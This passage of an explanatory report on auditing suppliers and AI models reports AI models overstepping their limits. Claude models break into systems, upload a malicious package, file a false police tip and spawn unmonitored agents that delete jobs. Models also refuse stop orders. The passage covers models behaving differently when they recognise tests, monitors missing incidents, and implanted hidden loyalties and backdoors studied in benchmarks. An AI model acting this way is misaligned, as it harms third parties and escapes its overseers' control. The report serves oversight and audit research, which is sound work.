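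In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Outsiders' automated scanners got it removed within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own search.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and among them was the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then ran a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 52, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

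Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, but there were only four. A search for internet access is also little help in detecting other kinds of trouble. An agent that collected permissions inside a company's own network might never have been among the 9.2 million.

All of this required complete transcripts, and the company learned more when it read them a second time. In July, it had treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. By September, it had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with some of the evidence changed, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

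Anthropic's monitoring software could make the same mistake. In tests, newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat it as if nothing real was at stake. Monitors that watch for such behaviour live and can block it did better. Before the summer, Anthropic mostly reviewed its tests by sampling transcripts afterwards. It has since added live checks that can stop a run and alert a person, and has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by agents.

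Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The last question was a good one because there was a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

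### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the break-ins and calls their real-world impact minimal. Claude mostly took these actions to get a task done, and each one extended its reach slightly beyond what anyone had approved.

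On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after the submission.

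The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. This saved detectives from wasting time on it, but it also meant that nobody in the police wondered where it had come from. Both Anthropic and the police had a record of the tip all along, but the police had no reason to look at theirs for almost 12 weeks, until Anthropic got in touch. Because the site had kept its spam, the police could then find the entry and confirm what had happened to it.

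### Agents that nobody was monitoring

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes a case that left no record to go back to. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and weren't monitored either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the machines. Anthropic discovered and stopped the agents after people noticed the missing jobs.

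Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is probably right, since a hurried engineer might make the same sort of error, but the company concedes that it can't confirm this without a record. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, the copying might well have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the episode. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's monitoring still had gaps when it published the report, though the company had said it was working on them.

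A second failure in the same report lasted much longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the filters against help with biological weapons for outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. It also switched off the log of what the filters would have flagged, so the log didn't reveal the gap. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic had kept transcripts separately, and it used a model to search those it still had. The search flagged 62 that didn't come from authorised testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The separate transcripts made it possible to investigate afterwards, much as the repair copies did in Athens.

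### Gains that break no pattern

Every alert in these cases depended on someone's expectation of what was normal: that an employee has one phone, that text messages arrive, or that jobs run until they finish. The intruders and agents were noticed because they violated these expectations, often through their own mistakes, such as the faulty update in Athens. More careful ones may have gone undetected and so be missing from the record.

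The hospital's agent would set off very few such alarms. An alert might fire when it first used a new supplier login, but the purchasing department would truthfully say that it had arranged the login. The agent's use of the manager's password might stand out. The rest of its growth came in approved steps a few weeks apart, and any software that learned what was normal from the previous month would have come to treat each step as normal before the next one. Orion's wide access also raised no suspicion, because its customers had granted it.

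A long log could still help somewhat, because it records what people do as well as what the agent does. The hospital's log would show when the clerk last corrected a timetable. As with the two inventories, an auditor would see the change only by comparing entries many months apart, and no alert in these cases made that comparison. She would then know that the hospital had stopped checking, but not whether the agent had encouraged this.

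## Testing outside the conditions the supplier expects

An auditor who compares old and new logs sees only the situations that happened to come up, so she can learn more by choosing the situations herself. A supplier usually knows which official tests its product has to pass. A pass shows that the product can behave well under test conditions, but it may behave differently elsewhere, as was discovered by accident in the most famous case.

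### Volkswagen on the road

By 2012, researchers knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases, on the road than in official laboratory tests. The United States had a stricter limit, which some diesels sold there apparently met. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use those cars to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and nobody was looking for fraud. The ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the vehicle-emissions centre at West Virginia University. The centre got the job and an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

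Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three cars in the spring of 2013: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They connected portable instruments to the exhaust and drove set routes in California that covered highways, city traffic and hills. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* adds that two of the three cars were also tested on rollers in a laboratory at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. Those two were the Volkswagens, and both met the limit in that test.

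| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of CARB's tests | At or below the limit on average |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) gives the road figures for the Volkswagens, and CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* gives the road figure for the BMW.

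The same two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, so the engineers hadn't picked cars with broken emissions controls. The BMW did well with the same kind of instruments on the same kind of roads, so the method was probably sound and a clean diesel was possible. But three cars were far too few to show how common the problem was, and the measurements couldn't show what caused it.

### From the anomaly to the admission

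The team presented its results in San Diego in spring 2014, with staff from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the audience, and delivered the final report on 15 May. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software.

In May 2015, CARB began testing updated cars to check whether the update had worked. As it described in a letter to Volkswagen that September, the cars still emitted too much on the road. It then changed its laboratory test to repeat one phase of the standard cycle, and NOx emissions kept rising as the test went on. A laboratory test can therefore also go outside the conditions the supplier expects, for instance by lasting longer than usual.

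None of Volkswagen's technical explanations fitted the new results. The regulators made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until it could account for those results. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that ran the emissions controls fully only when it detected an official test. The EPA announced the violation two weeks later. The ICCT notes that it covered about half a million cars in the United States.

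Volkswagen admitted cheating almost 16 months after the final report, although the regulators had seen this kind of cheating before. Carder and his university colleagues had helped expose similar devices in truck engines in 1998. The road test only found a discrepancy, and Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations as long as nobody tested them. The company seems to have confessed because the regulators could stop it selling next year's cars. An auditor without that kind of power might get only more explanations from the supplier.

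### The trains that stopped at other workshops

A Polish regional railway, Koleje Dolnośląskie, hired an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, to service its Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag. Some of the trains then wouldn't run and displayed no error. Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023) reports that SPS incurred 2 million zloty (€462,000) in penalties because it couldn't fix them. The railway initially concluded that SPS lacked the know-how and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee and found that they worked.

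To the railway, this was a fair test of whether a substitute could maintain these trains, and the substitute had failed. The railway could reasonably have decided that only the manufacturer could maintain them.

SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. They copied the software and stored settings from the trains' control computers and compared trains that ran with trains that didn't. They examined 29 trains from several operators and reported software locks in 24 of them. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes some of the locks' conditions. Some locks depended on a train's location, and the listed areas covered independent workshops. Another condition was standing still for more than 21 days. One train stopped working from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January each year. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021.

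One locked train could have had any number of faults, but by comparing many trains, the researchers could see which setting went with the failure. Changing that setting got the trains running again. The researchers did not fix the train with the calendar lock, because that meant altering the program itself, and the new version would have needed certification before the train could legally run. Poland's computer emergency response team considered their conclusions trustworthy.

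Newag strongly denies installing any locks. Its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function, and the company has suggested that competitors may have tampered with the software. It also passed on a theory that the researchers had caused the trouble. But Newag acknowledges in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software, which makes that theory very hard to maintain, though it doesn't show who wrote the locks.

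The legal dispute is mostly about whether anyone had the right to examine the trains' software. In Warsaw, Newag sued SPS and the researchers for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). Woźniak puts Newag's claim at almost 6 million zloty. The first hearing was on 28 August 2024, and the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private.

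A ruling by the EU's highest court allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag (2025) argues that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, so neither it nor anyone it hired was a lawful holder. The company also argues that the researchers changed only a stored setting and so corrected no error. This seems a strained reading of "error" for a train that won't move, and the researchers could hardly have known which setting to change without studying the program.

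Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains, as Poland's national prosecutor confirmed to parliament (Prokurator Krajowy, 2024). In July 2025, iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reported that there were now two Newag lawsuits, that three more trains had locked up the month before, and that Newag had at first refused to unlock them. There is less public information about the court cases after that, and their status in late 2026 is unclear.

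An organisation could avoid part of this trouble by agreeing on its right to test before signing a contract. Woźniak proposes that publicly funded systems come with full documentation, source code, and a licence that lets outside contractors modify the software.

### Oslo's buses inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested its buses before anything had gone wrong. It wanted to know whether their cameras could send pictures abroad and whether anyone could interfere with the buses remotely. In August 2025, it took a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an underground mine, where the rock blocked external signals.

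Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection, so there was no risk that they would transmit images. However, the Yutong bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that gave the manufacturer access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. This included access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable.

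Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's own wording is more cautious, and ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that Ruter stressed it had no evidence of such misuse. Yutong says it uses the vehicle data only for maintenance and improvement. The test examined Yutong's remote access to the buses and could not show what the company intended to do with it.

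Comparing these two buses can't show whether the difference in remote access came from the maker's nationality or the age of the design. The VDL bus was safer in this respect because it couldn't receive updates remotely, so a technician had to connect to it physically. It was also three years older. A new bus from any manufacturer that sends out remote updates might have given the same result as the other bus.

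The test was useful mainly for showing Ruter what to do next. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical functions and the outside world, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter could also delay incoming signals and examine an update before it reached the bus. Ruter began introducing these controls, planned firewalls and stricter purchasing requirements, and told the authorities. It expects later generations of buses to be harder to secure because their systems will be more tightly integrated.

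The hospital would find this harder to copy. Its scheduling agent probably runs on the vendor's computers, so cutting the connection would stop the agent along with any interference. The vendor could also change the model there without sending the hospital anything to inspect first.

### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's software detected official tests from signals such as a steering wheel that never turned. AI models can also pick up clues that they are being tested, such as a company that doesn't exist, a password left temptingly in view, or a task with no apparent purpose except to produce a score. A model's recognition that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness, and it may lead the model to behave differently from how it would in real use.

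People wrote Volkswagen's detection software on purpose, but a model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Its training material includes a great deal of writing about AI tests, and it may have learned to behave well in the sort of artificial scene that developers use for safety training. A model can also recognise a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would, so an overseer who sees good behaviour in a recognised test cannot tell from that alone whether the model would behave the same way outside it.

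The problem has already kept one outside tester from giving a formal assessment. Anthropic described the case in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had tried an early version and found no clear case of serious misalignment. But the model wrote so frequently about possibly being in a test that Apollo did not think its results were much evidence either way. A formal assessment would have needed substantial further experiments, so Apollo did not give one.

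There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo and OpenAI, 2025) reported that models took fewer covert actions when they treated a scenario as a test in their written reasoning than when they did not. The experiments used artificial scenarios and models that are now old, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

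In its follow-up to the myNetwork attack, the UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 5.5's restraint. Models can also mistake a real environment for a test, as Anthropic's did in the 2026 break-ins. A model that is careless when nothing seems to be at stake could do real damage in a deployment that looks artificial, as a hospital's training system full of invented patients might.

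Testers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning or its internal workings, but a model may respond to a clue without writing about it. A test built from real work is probably the closest equivalent to the road test of Volkswagen's cars. The institute did something close to this when it restarted models from the summary of a real incident and varied the facts. Even then, the added facts may have seemed odd to some models.

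### The SysAdmin benchmark

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tries to measure directly whether models take more access than their work requires. The benchmark makes a model the administrator of an isolated Linux machine. Following the rule of least privilege, the researchers define the minimum access and resources each task needs, then compare that with what the model took. Extra access doesn't count against the model if the task requires it, but anything beyond that can count as power-seeking, which the paper defines to also include evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

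In one task, the model has to create an account called "auditor" that can read the machine's logs and do nothing else. If the model also edits the permissions file to give itself full administrator rights without a password, it has taken access that the task didn't require.

Each run consisted of ten tasks in a row on the same machine and in the same conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers used four versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the automatic checks, one warned that someone would review its work for shortcuts, and one did both. With seven models, four versions, ten runs of each and ten tasks per run, this came to

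7 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 2,800 tasks

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, also acted as the judge. It read every record, including its own, and flagged 51 of the 2,800, or 1.82%. Two human annotators went through the flagged cases, and they agreed with 40 and rejected 11. The researchers corrected the rate with a standard formula,

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share that the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless cases that it correctly left alone, and q₁ is the share of real cases that it caught. They put q₀ at 2,749 out of 2,760, or 0.996, and q₁ at 1. The overall result is 1.43%, which is simply 40 out of 2,800. The rates for individual models varied:

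| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest figure. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and often started on them without waiting for instructions, inventing the details. Azarm and colleagues think much of this was hallucination, which makes the figure less alarming. An overseer should still want to know about the behavior, because an agent that invents its next task and does it has exceeded its authority, whatever the cause.

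The weakest assumption is probably that the judge missed nothing. The annotators first checked 51 unflagged tasks and found no power-seeking. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with power-seeking in almost 6% of unflagged tasks. Across all 2,749 unflagged tasks, that would be around 157 missed cases, compared with 40 confirmed ones. The annotators then checked more tasks and again found no power-seeking, so the upper limit is lower, but the paper doesn't report how many more they checked.

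To check that the judge could detect power-seeking at all, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro another 40 times with instructions to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist when someone tried to stop it. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and people confirmed the results. This check was sensible because it would have exposed a judge that flagged nothing. But an agent following orders to grab privileges is about as easy to catch as such behaviour gets, so the perfect score is little evidence that the judge would notice a single unnecessary permission in otherwise good work.

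The researchers had also tuned the judge to ignore some unneeded use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, because it had been flagging too much. But unnecessary access that is customary is one of the main things to look for if the concern is the slow growth of an agent's reach.

The models did worse at obeying orders to stop, which the power-seeking score leaves out. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert ordering the model to stop, with a code mentioned in its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, calling the order unverified, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it. Claude had some reason for suspicion, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user's message and an attacker could have copied the code. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message partway through a conversation.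 Still, an operator who needs to stop an agent quickly would want to test the stop order beforehand, through the channel that staff would actually use.

### From ten tasks to a year of work

The low rates are some evidence that these models don't have a strong habit of grabbing access whenever they can, since 2,800 opportunities would probably have revealed one. The threat of termination alone didn't raise the rate. The judge flagged 1% of tasks under that threat and 2% under neutral instructions, a difference of only seven cases.

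A small rate can still add up over a year. Suppose the hospital's agent does 50 tasks a day for 250 working days, or 12,500 in all. Grok 4 Fast had no flagged cases in 400 tasks, but if every task carried the same independent risk, that record would be compatible with a true rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%

and therefore with about 93 cases in the hospital's year. Real risks are not independent, and a hospital is not a Linux sandbox, so this is only an indication of how much 400 clean tasks leave open. Grok 4 Fast also stayed clean partly by giving up early. It completed at most 43% of its tasks, and a hospital would presumably choose a more persistent model.

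Task length may be part of the problem. The judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The pattern did not hold for every model, and longer tasks give a model more chances to do something wrong. Even so, these results give no reason to expect the rate from short tasks to stay the same in long ones. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions may be too short for power-seeking to develop and suggest tests that last days or weeks.

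The models may also have known they were being tested. The researchers made the machine realistic and checked the models' written thoughts for obvious signs of evaluation awareness. However, the models received a running score from automatic checks, and half of the runs included a warning about gaming tests, so the models had good reason to think they were being graded, even if they didn't know what the researchers were looking for. Apollo had already declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 because of evaluation awareness.

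The benchmark would also miss most of what happened at the hospital. Comparing the access the agent needed with the access it took would flag only the manager's password, because the agent needed its four supplier logins to order stock. The sandbox could not measure dependence either, because no clerk there stopped checking the work and no spreadsheet went out of date.

A model tampered with to favour one supplier when prices are close could also pass a test made up of Linux maintenance tasks, because none of them involve a purchase. Similarly, the malicious code in the event-stream attack stayed inactive on every machine without the Copay wallet.

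## Inspecting the product and the model inside it

An inspector who can look inside the product may find a harmful function without having to trigger it. But there are at least four things she could look at:

- The design describes what the product should do and how its parts connect.
- The source code is the text that programmers write and that other programmers can read.
- The finished program, or binary, is what the computer runs. A program called a compiler produces it from the source code, and people can read it only slowly and with special tools.
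- The running system is the binary in use, with its settings, its connections and any updates since installation.

An inspector who approves one of these still knows little about the next. At SolarWinds, the intruders inserted their backdoor while the company's machines were building the update, which may be why engineers who checked the code found no flaw. Suppose the hospital's auditor reads in the design that the scheduling agent can order only from approved suppliers. She still doesn't know whether the code enforces that rule, whether the vendor is running that code, or whether someone added a supplier to the list last week.

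### Thompson's compiler

Inspectors often ask for source code because it is the easiest of these to check for hidden functions. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) explained why even clean source code may not be enough. He described a compiler he had altered so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, the program would accept an extra password that he knew. The login program's source would look normal, but someone could still find the alteration in the compiler's own source. Thompson therefore made the compiler restore the alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete it from the source, and the backdoor would survive with no trace in any text that programmers normally read.

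Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Taken literally, this rules out almost all software, and the hospital will not write its own compiler. He also pointed out that someone could play the same trick at lower levels, down to the instructions built into a processor, where it would be even harder to detect. An inspector who approves source code is therefore also trusting, perhaps without realizing it, the tools that process it.

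Thompson's compiler may have been detectable. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes that relies on forum comments, reports that Thompson tried it out internally and that someone in another department noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If this second-hand story is true, a tiny anomaly in the finished program exposed something that nobody could have found in the source.

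### Reproducible builds

Programmers can check whether a finished program really came from its published source by making the build reproducible, so that the same source always produces exactly the same file. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes the source code and a list of everything needed to build it, including the exact version of the compiler and its settings.
2. The developer removes anything that would make two honest builds differ, such as the date and time, which many tools write into the file.
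3. Several independent parties build the program on their own machines.
4. Each party calculates a fingerprint of the result, known as a hash. This is a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
5. They compare their fingerprints with one another and with the fingerprint of the file that users download.

If all the fingerprints match, the released file almost certainly came from that source and nobody added anything while the developer was building it, because an attacker would have had to tamper with every builder's machine in the same way.

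A match doesn't show that the source is safe, because the builders would reproduce any backdoor it contained. They also have to start from the right source. People who built XZ from its release files, which differed from the public source, could all have produced the same program with a backdoor. Builders who all used the same altered compiler would also get the same altered program. David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a way to address the compiler problem: use a second, unrelated compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its source, then check whether the result matches the suspect compiler.

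A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. A leftover timestamp or a slightly different tool may have caused it, and someone has to investigate to find out.

### Who ran Britain's Huawei centre

Britain spent years trying to match source code to finished products in its telephone networks. Huawei became a major supplier to those networks after winning work on BT's network upgrade in 2004, and British security officials warned that the Chinese state might exploit Huawei's equipment. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

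Huawei owned the centre, paid for all of it and employed its staff, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The government vetted the staff to the level it requires for intelligence officers. The managing director at the time had worked for 40 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

In its 2013 report *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called this arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. The committee also found that Huawei did not start releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened.

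In its review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the UK Government decided to keep the centre's staff as Huawei employees. This gave them full access to the company's equipment, code and engineers, while Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have been an obstacle for outsiders. The government strengthened supervision instead. GCHQ took the lead in appointing senior staff, and an Oversight Board began work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and its members included government departments, BT and Vodafone. The government also paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not influencing the centre.

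In 2018, the staff completed 39 evaluations of products in isolation and three of products as part of an operator's actual network. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. GCHQ had told the committee that the equipment contained over a million lines of code and that it was "just impossible" to be sure of catching every problem.

### Why the centre could give only limited assurance

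In its 2017 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently under control. The Board lowered this to limited assurance in its 2018 report and explained its reasons in detail a year later.

One reason was that the centre could not show that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei built its software on machines that still contained many remnants of earlier builds, and it used outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same source. Huawei had achieved a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators could not use.

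The software was also poor. One release for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption package, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, the code made an unsafe function look like its safe replacement, and the board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators that year.

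The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that led this work, did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects. Huawei quoted that line in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software.

The NCSC's statement is only partly reassuring. An inspector would struggle to pick out a planted flaw among hundreds of accidental ones in the code, and an attacker might not need to plant one. The parliamentary committee wrote in 2013 that better engineering at Huawei would not protect Britain against deliberate weaknesses.

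By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight builds to their source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). But each match was a special project rather than a normal result of Huawei's process. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version separately.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the report found no overall improvement in software quality. By then, US sanctions were forcing Huawei to change the components in its products. In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some of these products because it doubted it could still provide enough assurance. The changes also made ten years of experience with Huawei's equipment less useful.

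### What an inspector can check in a model

Training produces an AI model's weights, which are numbers that nobody can read line by line like source code. An inspector can take a fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with the developer's. A match shows that nobody has altered the weights since the developer recorded the fingerprint, which is useful when a vendor claims to run an unmodified model. It doesn't show how the weights make the model behave, or whether someone tampered with the training.

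The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and the program that trained it, and outsiders rarely see either. With both, they could in principle repeat the training and compare the results, as with a reproducible build. For a large model this would be extremely expensive, and small differences in how computers do the calculations would probably prevent an exact match.

The hospital probably couldn't take the fingerprint, because it receives only the agent's output, not the file. An auditor without the file has to study how the model behaves.

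### AuditBench

A benchmark from February 2026 measures how well this kind of audit works. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to have hidden behaviours and then had an AI agent look for them. They chose 14 behaviours. Some showed up in ordinary conversation, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as giving nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. That made

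14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the experiment it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the model. The investigator can give the model raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, have the model write the user's next message, or force the model's answer to begin with particular words. The researchers tested each tool alone and with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together.

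| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

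The prompting tools depended on the helper. Without it, the investigator used them badly or ignored them, and in two thirds of the attempts where it could have used raw text, it never did. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, now an old model, and a more capable one might need less help.

A good tool helped the investigator find favouritism in the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The investigator rarely found the behaviour in ordinary chat, but when it had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

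Tools that examine or adjust a model's internal activity were less useful. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them. The tools helped with particular behaviours. One, which breaks internal activity down into recognisable topics, raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one attempt in 16 to eight in 16, though some of the other tools did better.

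Success rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Continuing raw text with a helper worked in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The hardest models had learned theirs from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On those, the average success rate across the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

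A real audit would probably be harder. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, and the investigator knew it. An attempt also counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. The results therefore don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, which could be a serious problem. The adjustment for honesty often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by this kind of narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge in a less concentrated way.

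### Secret loyalties

One of the 14 behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which the researchers called a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, defines the term more exactly. A model is secretly loyal if what it writes or does advances the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or someone else with power.

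The definition requires a lack of disclosure because customers can object or go elsewhere if a developer openly instructs its model to recommend the developer's own products. The coding models that favoured their makers' cloud services are a borderline case, since the makers did not disclose the bias but may not have intended it.

The paper also gives an example from real use. xAI's Grok 4 systematically consulted the views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. In July 2025, xAI said it had not intended this. Looking up Musk's opinions falls short of working for him, and people could see the model doing it, but nobody had told users to expect it.

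Audits can miss secret loyalties, including ones that researchers have planted themselves.

### Choosing who inspects

The same inspection can be more or less convincing depending on who carries it out.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Source code, build machines, training data and weights | None, because it is judging its own work | Lowest, because it already has the staff and the material |
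| Customer | Often only the finished product or the model's answers, unless the contract allows more | Independent of the supplier, but it has interests of its own | Each customer repeats the work, and small ones may not be able to afford it |
| Independent body | Whatever the supplier grants or the law requires | Highest, if the supplier can't control its funding, its choice of targets or its reports | High, because it needs scarce experts and has to protect trade secrets |

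An audit's success can depend on how much access the auditors have to the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed.

This seems to conflict with AuditBench, where the best tools didn't need the weights. But those tools required the investigator to send the model raw text or choose the first words of its answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A supplier might not let customers do either. AuditBench also gave its investigator no training data to search, so it didn't test what may be one of the main advantages of inside access.

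Whether a customer can inspect a model independently depends on whose influence it is looking for. A US government agency would want to know if a model secretly favoured China or the model's developer. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the agency would have much less reason to look for a model that favoured the agency's own leaders. The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

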